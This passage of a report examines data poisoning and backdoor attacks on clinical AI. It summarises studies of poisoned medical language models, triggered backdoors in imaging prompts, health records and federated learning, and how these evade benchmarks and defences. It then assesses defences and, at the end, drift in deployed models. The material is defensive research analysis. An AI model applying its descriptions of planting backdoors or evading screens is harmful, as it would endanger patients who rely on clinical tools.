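Alber and colleagues' attack had no trigger either, but its effect was small. It also involved more text than the percentage suggests, since 0.001% of a 260-billion-token training set would be 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,550 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. That might be a sizeable part of the model's training text on a narrow medical topic.

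Besides gibberish and language switching, Souly and colleagues tested a third behaviour, in which a fine-tuned model complied with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success rate. None of the three behaviours is a medical error. Giving a believable but wrong dose for one type of patient is more complex to learn than producing gibberish, and the team left open whether complex behaviours need more poisoned examples.

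The experiments included no images. A constant number of poisoned samples is plausible for a simple image backdoor, since the calculation above does not depend on the type of data, but confirming it would require an experiment that keeps the number of poisoned scans fixed while the clean dataset grows. One table in the paper by Abtahi and colleagues makes the clinical evidence look stronger than it is. Under the heading "Clinical documentation and diagnosis", it lists 250 to 500 samples and success rates of 60% to 80% for models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. The model sizes and sample counts match those of Souly and colleagues, who tested no clinical task.

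### Medical images

Many recent imaging models can compare a picture with a written description. A company can adapt one to a new task by prompt learning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains only a short string of numbers, called the prompt, that goes before each description. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in such prompts for four medical foundation models, using three collections of chest X-rays and three of tissue images.

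Each prompt was trained on 32 images per category, and 5% of the images were poisoned. That is about three of the 64 images in a task with two categories. However, the attacker has a great deal of control. For instance, a dishonest service company trains the prompt for a customer and adjusts the trigger (a small patch plus noise too faint to see) at the same time.

| Model and X-ray collection | Accuracy with a clean prompt | Accuracy with a poisoned prompt | Images with the trigger that got the attacker's label |
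|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 60.3% | 61.0% | 99.5% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 58.2% | 63.6% | 99.9% |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 35.1% | 36.8% | 99.6% |

The two accuracy columns measure performance on images without the trigger. In five of the six rows accuracy rose or barely fell, so a routine check would have found nothing. MedCLIP lost 11 points on the MIMIC X-rays, which a careful buyer might notice. The comparison is imperfect, because Khan and colleagues took the clean-prompt figures from an earlier paper and produced the others themselves. On tissue images, the attack succeeded 82% to 98% of the time.

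A radiology technician who can add images but has no part in training the prompt is in a weaker position. BadNets, an older attack that Khan and colleagues include for comparison, is closer to that case because it uses a fixed patch and doesn't adjust the trigger to the model. It worked on 94% to 100% of the X-rays with BioMedCLIP, but on 28% to 51% with MedCLIP. The near-perfect results in the table are therefore partly due to the attacker's control of training.

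Khan and colleagues also moved poisoned prompts and their triggers from one model to another. An attack made for MedCLIP lost less than 10 percentage points of its effectiveness on BioMedCLIP, while attacks made for BioMedCLIP weakened considerably on MedCLIP. A company that downloads a prompt from a public website can't assume that using it with a different model makes it safe.

In federated learning, the attacker can be one of the participating hospitals. *Secure yet fragile* tests such an attack on models that combine images and text, using three public collections of medical images. When the server used plain averaging, the method described in the first section, the backdoor's success rate reached 99.93% on colon tissue and 100% on kidney cells. With FedPer, a method in which each participant keeps part of the model private, the rate was 0% on CT images of organs, but FedPer was highly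 vulnerable on kidney cells. A hospital group could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a test on a single collection.

### Health records

Three older experiments attacked models that predict whether a hospital patient will die. In patient records, a trigger can be a pattern of slightly altered measurements rather than a visible mark. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) poisoned less than 5% of the data and reached an average success rate of 97% against three types of model. The attack required no knowledge of the models, and the altered records were statistically similar to real ones.

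The survey *SoK* (2024) includes a similar test on data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. With 1% of the data poisoned, a backdoor in logistic regression, one of the simplest prediction methods, worked 94% of the time and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. *BadCLM* (2024) targeted ClinicalBERT, a language model for clinical text. The attack could make the model predict survival for patients who died, or death for patients who survived, and it worked about 90% of the time in either direction. Accuracy on clean records stayed at about 89%.

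These results suggest that small models are vulnerable too. Logistic regression has one adjustable value for each measurement, plus a constant, and a statistician can read them all. A manufacturer that chose it because it is easy to inspect would still have to check for values that make no medical sense.

### What ordinary tests missed

In most of these experiments, the poisoned model did well on ordinary tests, but the reasons differed. A backdoor stays hidden because the test data don't contain the trigger. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the drug advice went unnoticed only because the benchmarks covered other topics. Asking the poisoned GPT-4o the vaccine question for a few dozen patients would have revealed the change.

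The tests of Das and colleagues failed because they measured how fluent an answer was and how closely its wording matched a reference answer. Replacing one drug name with another barely changes either score, although the drug name is the word that matters most to the patient.

The benchmark results are also more mixed than usually reported. Yang and colleagues tested clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o on three public sets of medical questions and described their scores as being at the same level. However, the version with poisoned drug advice scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, against 67.7% for its clean counterpart, a gap of about three standard errors. On MedMCQA, the version with poisoned vaccine advice was 3.7 points behind its clean counterpart. Both gaps are probably real. The versions with poisoned advice on diagnostic tests scored slightly higher than the clean ones on all three sets.

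A buyer would still have had trouble using those differences to detect an attack. The clean version that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned for diagnostic tests scored 61.6% on PubMedQA, and the poisoned drug version scored 61.2%. Someone who saw only the second score would have had no reason to suspect poisoning. Yang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from malicious ones, and report an accuracy below 1%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the figure probably counts only the malicious answers, nearly all of which GPT-4 accepted.

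Comparing a model's scores before and after training can also mislead. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained general language models on false statements and matching copies on true ones. One model's score on MMLU, a broad benchmark, fell by 8.0 points after training on false statements about the spleen. Training on true statements about the spleen lowered the score by only 0.2 points less, so most of the decline came from the extra training itself. For a model trained on statements about capital cities, the difference between false and true training was 0.3 points.

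Asking a model directly about the poisoned fact is a better test, but it isn't reliable either. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a model answers yes-or-no questions about a country's capital, and a fixed program uses the answers to choose one of eight cities. After training on 1,000 false statements per fact, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. In the game, however, the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after the models were trained on true statements.

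The error could also go the other way. In a run with 500 false statements per fact, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those apparently sound facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one. A clinical model might give the right answer about a drug interaction and still include both drugs in a treatment plan. Nobody has shown this with a medical model, and the effect in the game was clearest in small models. Still, the result is a good reason to test the task a model will perform as well as the facts behind it.

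### Laboratory conditions and hospital practice

How much of this would happen in a hospital depends first on the attacker's access. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues and Joe and colleagues, attackers only had to get altered data into the training set, while in those of Khan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, they controlled the training itself. An attacker could realistically have that control when a company downloads a ready-made model or prompt, but those experiments are weak evidence of what a technician could do through an image archive.

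To use a backdoor in the triage model, the attacker would also have to add the trigger to a patient's X-ray at the customer's hospital. An intruder who can do that may have simpler ways to cause harm, such as deleting the image or changing the reading list. Text triggers are easier to deliver because an ordinary phrase could serve as one and might appear in a clinical note without further action by the attacker.

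Several of these experiments used data from the same Boston hospital. Joe and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and the *SoK* experiment all used its MIMIC-III dataset, which covers patients from 2001 to 2012, and the MIMIC X-rays also come from there. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies at different hospitals would be. Some of the models were also far from good enough to sell. With a clean prompt, BioMedCLIP classified only 35% of the MIMIC X-rays correctly. An attack may behave differently on a model that has passed a regulator's review.

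None of these experiments measured what clinicians did with the models' answers. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of Alber and colleagues' study, warns that poisoned models could compromise patient safety. That concern is reasonable, but the study counted harmful answers and did not measure harm to patients. Carew, a physician who commented on the study for JournalFeed, uses medical AI tools to supplement established databases and remains critical of the tools' answers. A doctor who works this way would probably catch some of the errors.

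It is unclear how many poisoned outputs clinicians would catch. Yang and colleagues found a model recommending ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease, which a pharmacist should question. But they also point out that language models can write plausible justifications for wrong conclusions. A triage score comes with no explanation to check, and a radiologist sees an image that was ranked too low only after the delay. Measuring how many errors clinicians catch would require an experiment in which they work through cases with clean and poisoned models without knowing which is which.

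Some researchers think the experiments may understate the danger. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier as training sets grow, because there are more places to insert false material while the attacker's task stays the same size. Yang and colleagues found no sign that newer models resist attacks better. GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4, and Llama-3.3 70B was more susceptible than the older Llama-2 models. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about models on sale in 2026.

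Poisoning can also do much damage that the attacker's success rate doesn't measure. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, Gemma-2-9B chose the false capital 10.3 percentage points more often after false training than after true training, but its overall accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points. Many of its new wrong answers were cities that nobody had planted. In a clinical model, such errors would look like ordinary poor performance, and an investigator searching for one specific wrong answer would overlook them.

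The argument about growing training sets is most convincing for models that learn from the open web. Even there, Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because a backdoor from pretraining would have to survive later safety training, and earlier studies disagree about whether it would. The triage manufacturer gets its X-rays from 20 hospitals it can name, so the argument applies mainly to any foundation model it builds on. Fine-tuning that model on clean X-rays might weaken a backdoor, but the manufacturer couldn't easily check, because it wouldn't know what trigger to look for.

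## Tests of controls on training data and models

A manufacturer that doesn't know an attacker's trigger can still restrict what enters the training set, limit how much any one image influences the model, and check the trained model in ways that don't depend on the trigger. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a different survey from the *SoK* in the previous section, reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors. Nearly 60% of the defences acted after training and fewer than 5% acted before it, when the triage manufacturer has the most control.

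The survey also gives reason to distrust published success rates. Researchers tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, collections of tiny images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Only about 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments, and many defences that did well on digits failed on larger photographs. They used no medical images and left every defence at its default settings, so some defences might do better with tuning.

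### Provenance, hashes and signatures

Access control limits who can add or change training images, and hashes show whether anyone has changed them. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, 32 bytes long for the common SHA-256. Changing one pixel produces a different value, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same value. The triage manufacturer could store the hashes of its million images in 32 megabytes, then hash that list to get a single value for the whole dataset. A digital signature also shows who sent the data. The hospital signs each hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

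A hash proves that an image has not changed since the hash was computed, but not that the image was sound before then. If a technician adds a bright square to an image an hour before the manufacturer receives and hashes it, the altered image still gets a valid hash. Hashing at the scanner shortens that gap, but hospitals then remove patients' names before sending images, which changes the file and its hash. The provenance record therefore has to link the hash from before that step to the hash from after it. Labels need their own signatures, since an attacker can do as much damage by changing a label as by changing an image.

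Cryptography provides very strong evidence that hashes and signatures can detect changes made after they are created. How much poisoning they would prevent in a hospital depends on how many attackers act before the hash is created and how many act after. The same distinction applies to models. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, planted false medical facts in a model by editing 1.1% of its parameters, while its performance on other tasks held up. A hospital that checks the developer's signature would reject a copy edited after signing, but a model edited inside the developer's company before signing would pass the check.

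Hashes can also expose careless data handling. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, found 49 pairs of identical files in a public collection of skin images, and 17 of the pairs were split between the training and test sets. Removing those 17 test images changed the results by less than 0.16 percentage points. A manufacturer could run the same comparison to catch an attacker who submits one image many times, but the attacker could evade this check by compressing each copy slightly differently.

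### Screening the training images

Some poison will carry a valid signature, so the manufacturer also has to look at the images. The simplest screen is a second reading, in which radiologists label a random sample again without seeing the first label. Suppose an attacker relabelled 250 of one hospital's 50,000 images, or 0.5%. A sample of s images from that hospital contains at least one of them with probability

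1 − 0.995ˢ

which is 95% for 600 images. If the manufacturer doesn't know which hospital to suspect, it needs 600 from each of the 20, or 12,000 in all.

Reviewers could find a relabelled image without recognising it as the attacker's work. The 600 images would include about three of these, along with 18 to 30 honest disagreements if radiologists differ in 3% to 5% of cases, the range that Abtahi and colleagues give. The attacker's three labels might stand out if they were plainly wrong, but not if they were doubtful. A second reading also misses clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters the image and leaves the correct label in place.

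Automatic screens look for traces that the human eye would miss. After a first training run, the inner layers of the network turn each image into a list of numbers, called its representation. For each label, let hᵢ be the representation of image i, μ the average, and v the direction in which the representations vary most. The spectral signatures method gives each image the score

sᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)²

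and the manufacturer removes the images with the highest scores before training again. Activation clustering uses the same representations but divides each label's images into two groups and treats an unusually small group as suspect. Both methods assume that the trigger leaves a distinctive trace and that poisoned images are a minority within their label.

Abad and colleagues tested spectral signatures alongside other defences. The table gives their results on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, with 1% of the training data poisoned. The figures are averages over several attacks and network types.

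| Defence | What it does | Attack success | Accuracy with 1% poison | Accuracy with no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Removes outliers and retrains | 63.5% | 57.9% | 69.1% |
| Metasift | Looks for a clean subset to train on | 22.7% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| PDB | Plants a harmless backdoor of the defender's own during training | 36.7% | 64.8% | 71.6% |
| NAD | Retrains the finished model on clean data | 33.2% | 64.5% | 68.3% |

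Spectral signatures kept accuracy fairly high but left the backdoor working on most images. Results on one dataset can be a poor guide to results on another. Metasift ruined the model here, but on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, it was the only defence that scaled, holding attack success to about 1% or less with accuracy between 66% and 80%. A manufacturer would have to run its own trial on chest X-rays before relying on any result in this table.

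*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) comes closer to the triage example. It describes a free tool that combines the two methods. Its medical benchmark is PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays reduced to 28 × 28 pixels, and the trigger is a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in one corner. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, the equivalent square would be more than 200 pixels across, and a radiologist would notice it. Detecting this trigger is a reasonable first test, but it would be weak evidence that the tool can find a faint trigger at full resolution.

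An adaptive attacker can also keep poisoned samples from looking like outliers. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) describes an attack that places poisoned samples close to clean data with the same label. The attack can evade both SEVER, which removes statistical outliers, and a defence that compares each sample with its nearest neighbours.

### Rare diseases and minority patients

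A screen that removes unusual images will also remove some legitimate images of unusual patients. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) tested a defence called EPIc, which discards samples that look isolated during training. EPIc discarded legitimate samples from under-represented groups more often than those from well-represented groups. Overall accuracy overstated how well the defence performed.

Suppose a screen of the triage model's training data catches 90% of 250 poisoned images and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. It would flag 225 poisoned images and about 10,000 sound ones, so only about 2% of the flagged images would be poisoned. Suppose also that the training set has 100 examples of a rare finding and the screen flags 30 of them because they look odd. Deleting every flagged image would remove 1% of the model's ordinary images, which would hardly matter, but 30% of its examples of the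 rare finding.

One remedy is to quarantine flagged images and have someone read them. At a minute each, 10,000 images take about 170 hours, which a manufacturer could manage once a quarter but not for every trial run. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* instead proposes searching for outliers within each combination of label and patient group, so that an elderly woman's X-ray is compared with those of other elderly women who have the same label. This also makes poisoned images easier to detect than when they are mixed with the clean data of a whole class. But the manufacturer needs reliable records of who belongs to which group, and the method becomes fragile when groups are tiny. If an attacker supplies 50 of the 100 examples of a rare finding, neither the clean nor the poisoned images are clearly the outliers.

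For rare findings, a second reading of every example is better than an automatic screen, and a radiologist can read a hundred images in a morning.

### Partition aggregation

Partition aggregation limits the damage from poisoned samples that get into the training data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. A hash of each sample determines its part, so an added sample can corrupt only one model and change at most one vote.

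If the leading answer has N₁ votes and the runner-up N₂, and ties go to the leading answer, the number of poisoned samples that can't change the result is

r = ⌊(N₁ − N₂) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 50 triage models vote 36 to 14 that an X-ray is urgent. Then r is 11, because 11 changed votes produce a tie at 25 to 25. The rule for ties matters. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives ties to the class with the lower number, so if the manufacturer numbered "routine" 0 and "urgent" 1, the same vote would be safe against only 10 samples. Altering an existing image also counts as two changes, since the new version may land in a different part, which reduces 11 added images to five altered ones.

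The guarantee needs no assumption about what the poison looks like, so knowing the defence doesn't help an attacker break it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data. It doesn't cover poison that all 50 models share, so even a unanimous vote would guarantee nothing if they all started from the same poisoned foundation model.

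Levine and Feizi's results show how much the guarantee depends on the task. They could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added samples on MNIST digits, but only nine on CIFAR-10. Accuracy falls because each model has less to learn from. With 50 parts, each triage model sees 20,000 images instead of a million, and on average two of the 100 examples of a rare finding. Withstanding 250 added images would take something like 1,000 models voting 750 to 250, each trained on only 1,000 images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using every sample in several models in a controlled way, but the manufacturer must train more models.

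The lethal dose conjecture suggests that no cleverer method will do fundamentally better. It holds that if a task takes at least n samples to learn, a training set of N samples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned samples. If triage takes 20,000 images to learn, a training set of a million images can tolerate about 50 poisoned ones. Suppose instead that the model needs 50 examples to recognise a rare finding, which appears once in 10,000 images. Then n is 500,000, and the same training set can tolerate only about two.

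The conjecture also qualifies the finding by Souly and colleagues that a larger training set did not protect ordinary models, because a larger set does help with partition aggregation. A manufacturer with ten million images could train 500 models on 20,000 each, and the same proportion of votes, 360 to 140, would withstand 110 poisoned samples instead of 11.

Signed provenance would allow a variation better suited to the triage example, in which the manufacturer trains a separate model on each of the 20 hospitals' images. A compromised hospital would then control only one vote, whether it sent 250 poisoned images or 50,000, and a vote of 16 to 4 would withstand six compromised hospitals. However, each model would learn from only one hospital's scanners and patients, and may perform poorly on images from the others.

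### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was invented to protect the people in a dataset, but the same mathematics limits a poisoner. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce different models. A training method M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

For k altered records the factor becomes e^(kε). Suppose that with clean data there is a 2% chance that training produces a model that misses a particular collapsed lung. If ε is 0.1 and an attacker alters 10 records, the factor is e¹, about 2.7, and the chance can rise to at most 5.4%. With 250 records the factor is e²⁵, about 72 billion, which puts the limit far above 100%, so it no longer constrains the attacker. Keeping the factor at 2.7 with 250 altered records would require an ε of 0.004.

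The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each example's effect on the parameters to a fixed maximum size and adds random noise. It needs a trusted training computer. Its practical versions allow a small probability that the guarantee fails, and this probability also grows with k. A smaller ε means more noise and normally lower accuracy. The drop in accuracy depends on the model and the data, so the manufacturer has to measure it on its own X-rays, separately for rare findings, which have few examples to average the noise away.

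*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports a related problem in a filter for this kind of training. On a set of coloured digits, the filter removed samples from minority groups more often and made the model less useful for those groups. The researchers planted a test sample and measured how strongly the model revealed its presence. The measured ε was at least 1.145 for a minority sample and 0.043 for a majority one, which correspond to factors (e^ε) of about 3.1 and 1.04. A model has to memorise an unusual example because few others contain the same information, so a filter against memorisation will tend to remove it. This explanation does not depend on the images being digits, so it could also apply to chest X-rays, although they are very different images.

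### Robust averaging in federated learning

In federated learning, the images stay at the hospitals, so the manufacturer can only compare the updates that hospitals send. Suppose five hospitals send values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 for one parameter. The fifth value raises the plain average to 10.8, but the median is 1.0, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is 1.03. Krum works on whole updates instead of single parameters. It adds up each update's squared distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the smallest total.

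All three assume that honest hospitals send similar updates. Their updates often differ because each hospital has its own patients, imaging protocols and equipment (*OptiGradTrust*, 2025). A children's hospital would send unusual updates every time, and a rule that discounts outliers would discount them along with malicious ones.

Malkani's experiments are the most informative test because they use real divisions between hospitals, in groups of four to six. Earlier studies typically split standard datasets among 20 to 100 artificial participants. Small groups limit which defences can be used. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 hospitals to tolerate f attackers, so it is invalid with four hospitals and one attacker. Bulyan, a stricter related method, needs 4f + 3 and was invalid in all of Malkani's experiments. With 20 hospitals, the triage manufacturer could use Krum against up to eight attackers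 and Bulyan against up to four.

Malkani first measured how much each rule reduces performance when every hospital is honest. The scores in the table give each hospital equal weight. The heart disease score is accuracy, the breast cancer score measures how well the model ranks patients by survival, and the skin image score is accuracy averaged over lesion types.

| Rule | Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Breast cancer, 6 regions | Skin lesions, 6 centres |
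|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Krum | Invalid | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |

Centred clipping, which shortens updates that lie too far from a reference point, barely reduced performance. Krum reduced it by 13 points on breast cancer because it repeatedly selected the update from Canada, the region with the fewest patients.

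Either a small or a large hospital could look most like an attacker. In the heart disease data it was a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients, and the median gave it about half an equal share of influence. In the other two datasets, the larger institutions tended to send the more distant updates. The median cut the influence of the biggest skin centre, which held 53.4% of the images, to about half an equal share and gave the smallest centre more than its share.

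Weighting hospitals by size can let one large hospital control the model. A weighted median takes the value at which the cumulative weight passes 50%, so a hospital with 53.4% of the weight always supplies that value. Its update became the model even when every hospital was honest. When that hospital attacked, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing. Malkani recommends selecting updates by count first and applying weights only afterwards.

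With one attacker and equal weights, the plain average lost 8.8 points on breast cancer, compared with 1.5 to 2.9 for the robust rules, and 9.4 points on skin lesions, compared with 2.2 to 5.5. On heart disease, the robust rules gave no clear advantage. Part of any loss comes from missing data, since an attacking hospital no longer contributes honest data. Malkani separated this loss from the effect of the attack by training again without the attacker. When the largest heart hospital attacked, the median lost 19.1 points from the hospital's absence and nothing measurable from the attack, so a manufacturer that saw only the total loss would have wrongly rejected the median as a defence.

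An attacker who understands the rule can do more damage. One attack in the study sends values one standard deviation from the honest average, close enough to pass as an ordinary hospital's. In the heart disease test, using the median was worse than having no defence, because the attack lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points under the median and by a negligible 0.3 points under the plain average.

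Malkani tested simple models against attacks that lower overall accuracy, and none of the attacks planted a backdoor. The results are good evidence about this kind of sabotage by a hospital, but they don't show that centred clipping would stop a hospital from planting a backdoor, which changes the model's output only on images that contain a trigger.

### Checks and repairs after training

A manufacturer that buys a model has no training data to screen, and may have to look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Trigger search tries to reconstruct it. Neural Cleanse, the best-known version, takes clean images and, for each possible label t, looks for the smallest patch that makes the model choose t:

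minimise over m and p: Σ L(f((1 − m)·xᵢ + m·p), t) + λ|m|

Here m marks which pixels the patch covers, p is its content, and λ sets the penalty on patch size. If most labels need a large patch and one needs only a few pixels, that label probably has a backdoor. The method assumes that the trigger is small and that there are enough labels for one to stand out. The triage model has only two labels, "urgent" and "routine", so there is almost nothing to compare.

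Abad and colleagues poisoned 10 models and tested whether Neural Cleanse and two similar methods could identify them. The methods detected successful BadNets-type attacks, which use a fixed patch, but did not detect Narcissus, a clean-label attack.

Pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. The manufacturer runs clean images through the model, deletes the internal units that stay inactive, and trains the rest a little further on clean data. This assumes the backdoor uses its own units. An attacker who controls training can make the backdoor share units with the ordinary task, so deleting them damages both. NAD also repairs a model with clean data. It did fairly well on CIFAR-100, as the earlier table shows, but severely reduced accuracy on ImageNet.

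Khan and colleagues planted backdoors in the prompts of medical imaging models and also built a prompt-level defence called DePLe. Across four models and six collections of X-rays and tissue images, DePLe reduced the backdoor more consistently than altering each image before it reached the model, and largely preserved ordinary accuracy. These results are encouraging, but the same team designed the attack and the defence, and an independent attacker might find a way round DePLe.

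Models that show their reasons are not automatically safer, because an attacker can manipulate the explanation along with the answer. PIP-Net classifies an image by pointing to patches that resemble examples it has learned, which should let a doctor notice a strange reason. *Birds look like cars* (2025) planted disguised backdoors in PIP-Net models for skin lesions and bone X-rays. The attack was considerably harder on the bone X-ray models, perhaps because they were already harder to train.

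Tests on clean held-out images miss backdoors, but they are still needed to find general sabotage and errors confined to one group of patients. But if someone at a hospital relabels elderly women's collapsed lungs as routine and the manufacturer draws its test images from the same archive, the test will count the poisoned model's errors as correct. The manufacturer would do better to take test images from two or three hospitals that never supply training data. Most of the other checks in this section also need such a set, because they start from images that the manufacturer knows to be clean.

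### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

For language models, the manufacturer can check answers as the model produces them. Alber and colleagues, whose poisoned models kept their scores on standard benchmarks, developed a screen that extracts the medical claims in an answer and flags any that a biomedical knowledge graph doesn't support. The graph stores each fact as two terms and a relationship, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". The screen works without knowledge of the attack and can also catch false statements that poisoning didn't cause.

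According to NYU Langone, the screen worked in near-real time and had a sensitivity of 91.9%, so it missed about one harmful output in 12. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the same sensitivity, a precision of 81.3% and a combined F1 score of 85.7%. At that precision, about four in five flagged outputs were harmful. The figures are slightly inconsistent, since an F1 of 85.7% implies a precision of 80.3%, but the difference is too small to matter.

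The screen's precision would be much lower in a hospital where harmful answers are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful and the screen wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would catch about nine harmful answers and raise about 500 false alarms. Clinicians who see about 55 false alarms for every real one may soon stop reading the alarms.

A graph of general facts also misses errors that depend on the patient. In the experiment by Yang, Jin and colleagues, a poisoned model recommended ibuprofen for someone with kidney disease, which is dangerous. A graph could support that recommendation because ibuprofen does relieve pain. A graph also flags correct advice about new treatments as wrong until someone adds them. Attackers can also target the graph itself. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) investigated whether someone could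 use AI-written papers to corrupt graphs built from the medical literature. A graph that experts maintain by hand would be harder to poison, though slower to update. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checks against knowledge bases as one of several layers, along with tests for deliberate misinformation.

### Choosing a combination

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, argues that matching each defence to the attacks it could plausibly stop makes the gaps easier to see. The table matches the controls above to attacks in this way. "Strong" evidence means a mathematical proof or long experience with the method, within its assumptions, and does not imply a trial in a hospital.

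| Control | What it can stop | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hashes for data and models | Changes after signing | Key management, and a record of every legitimate change | Strong for tampering, none for data that were bad before signing |
| Second reading of a sample | Plainly wrong labels | Radiologists' time | Simple statistics; misses clean-label attacks |
| Automatic screening | Triggers that leave a clear trace | Loss of rare cases, or hours of manual review | Mixed on photographs, little on clinical images |
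| Partition aggregation | Any attack below a known number of samples | Many models, each with less data | Strong as mathematics, but small guarantees on harder images |
| Differential privacy | Influence of a handful of records | Accuracy, probably most for rare cases | Strong as mathematics, but no useful limit at 250 records |
| Robust averaging | Crude sabotage by a few hospitals | Up to 5 points for the median, more for Krum | Moderate, on real hospital data with simple models |
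| Trigger search | Small fixed triggers | Computing time and clean images | Moderate on photographs, poor fit for two-label models |
| Pruning and other repairs | Some backdoors in purchased models | Accuracy, sometimes severely | Mixed on photographs; early medical results for prompts |
| Held-out tests by patient group | General sabotage and errors in one group | Independent images and labels | Strong for visible errors, none for hidden triggers |
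| Knowledge-graph screening | False general claims in text | False alarms and upkeep of the graph | One medical study, with 91.9% sensitivity |

The best places for the triage manufacturer to start are signed provenance, a second reading of all rare findings, and a test set from hospitals outside the training group. These controls cost much less than training 1,000 models, and they don't discard unusual patients' data. They might still fail against 250 well-made backdoor images from a trusted technician, and no control in the table has stopped that attack in a realistic clinical test.

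## What records of deployed models show about drift, recalls and attacks

Most of the problems that hospitals and regulators have recorded in deployed clinical models look like ordinary drift and faults rather than the attacks demonstrated in experiments. The best-known case dates from 2020, when a US hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed its patient population. Finlayson and colleagues described the case a year later in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and reviews such as *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* still cite it as a warning.

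*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted one model's alerts before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. The model flagged 9% of patients per day three weeks before that case and 21% three weeks after, although the number of patients had fallen by 35%. The loss of healthier patients explains part of the rise. If hospitals had sent home only patients whom the model wouldn't have flagged, the original 953 daily alerts would have covered 14% of the 6,634 patients who remained. The rest of the rise came from 410 additional alerts a day. Some of those may have been correct, since Covid-19 can lead to sepsis, but the alert counts don't show how many.

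Ward staff could easily notice a 43% rise in alerts within six weeks, but the drift that researchers have measured since then was much harder for staff to see.

### A risk score for five million veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) scores more than five million people a year for their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 with the original formula and compared them with what happened to the patients. Several VA offices treat the top tenth of scores as high-risk. The share of these high-risk veterans who went into hospital or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% in the 2016 group to 14.3% in the 2020 group. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this change added about 18,000 false alarms.

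The AUROC, a common summary of performance, would not have revealed this because it stayed stable throughout. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't.

Most of the decline has a simple cause. Hospital stays and deaths became rarer, falling from 3.76% of veterans to 2.97%, but the score is a percentile rank, so it flags about a tenth of veterans however healthy they are. In 2016 the model flagged 48.4% of the veterans who had the outcome and 8.5% of those who didn't. If those two rates had stayed the same while the outcome became rarer, the share of correct flags would have been

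(0.484 × 0.0297) / (0.484 × 0.0297 + 0.085 × 0.9703) ≈ 14.8%

So label shift, the change in P(Y) described in the first section, accounts for roughly 3.5 of the 4 points, and the rest comes from a worse fit between the model and its patients.

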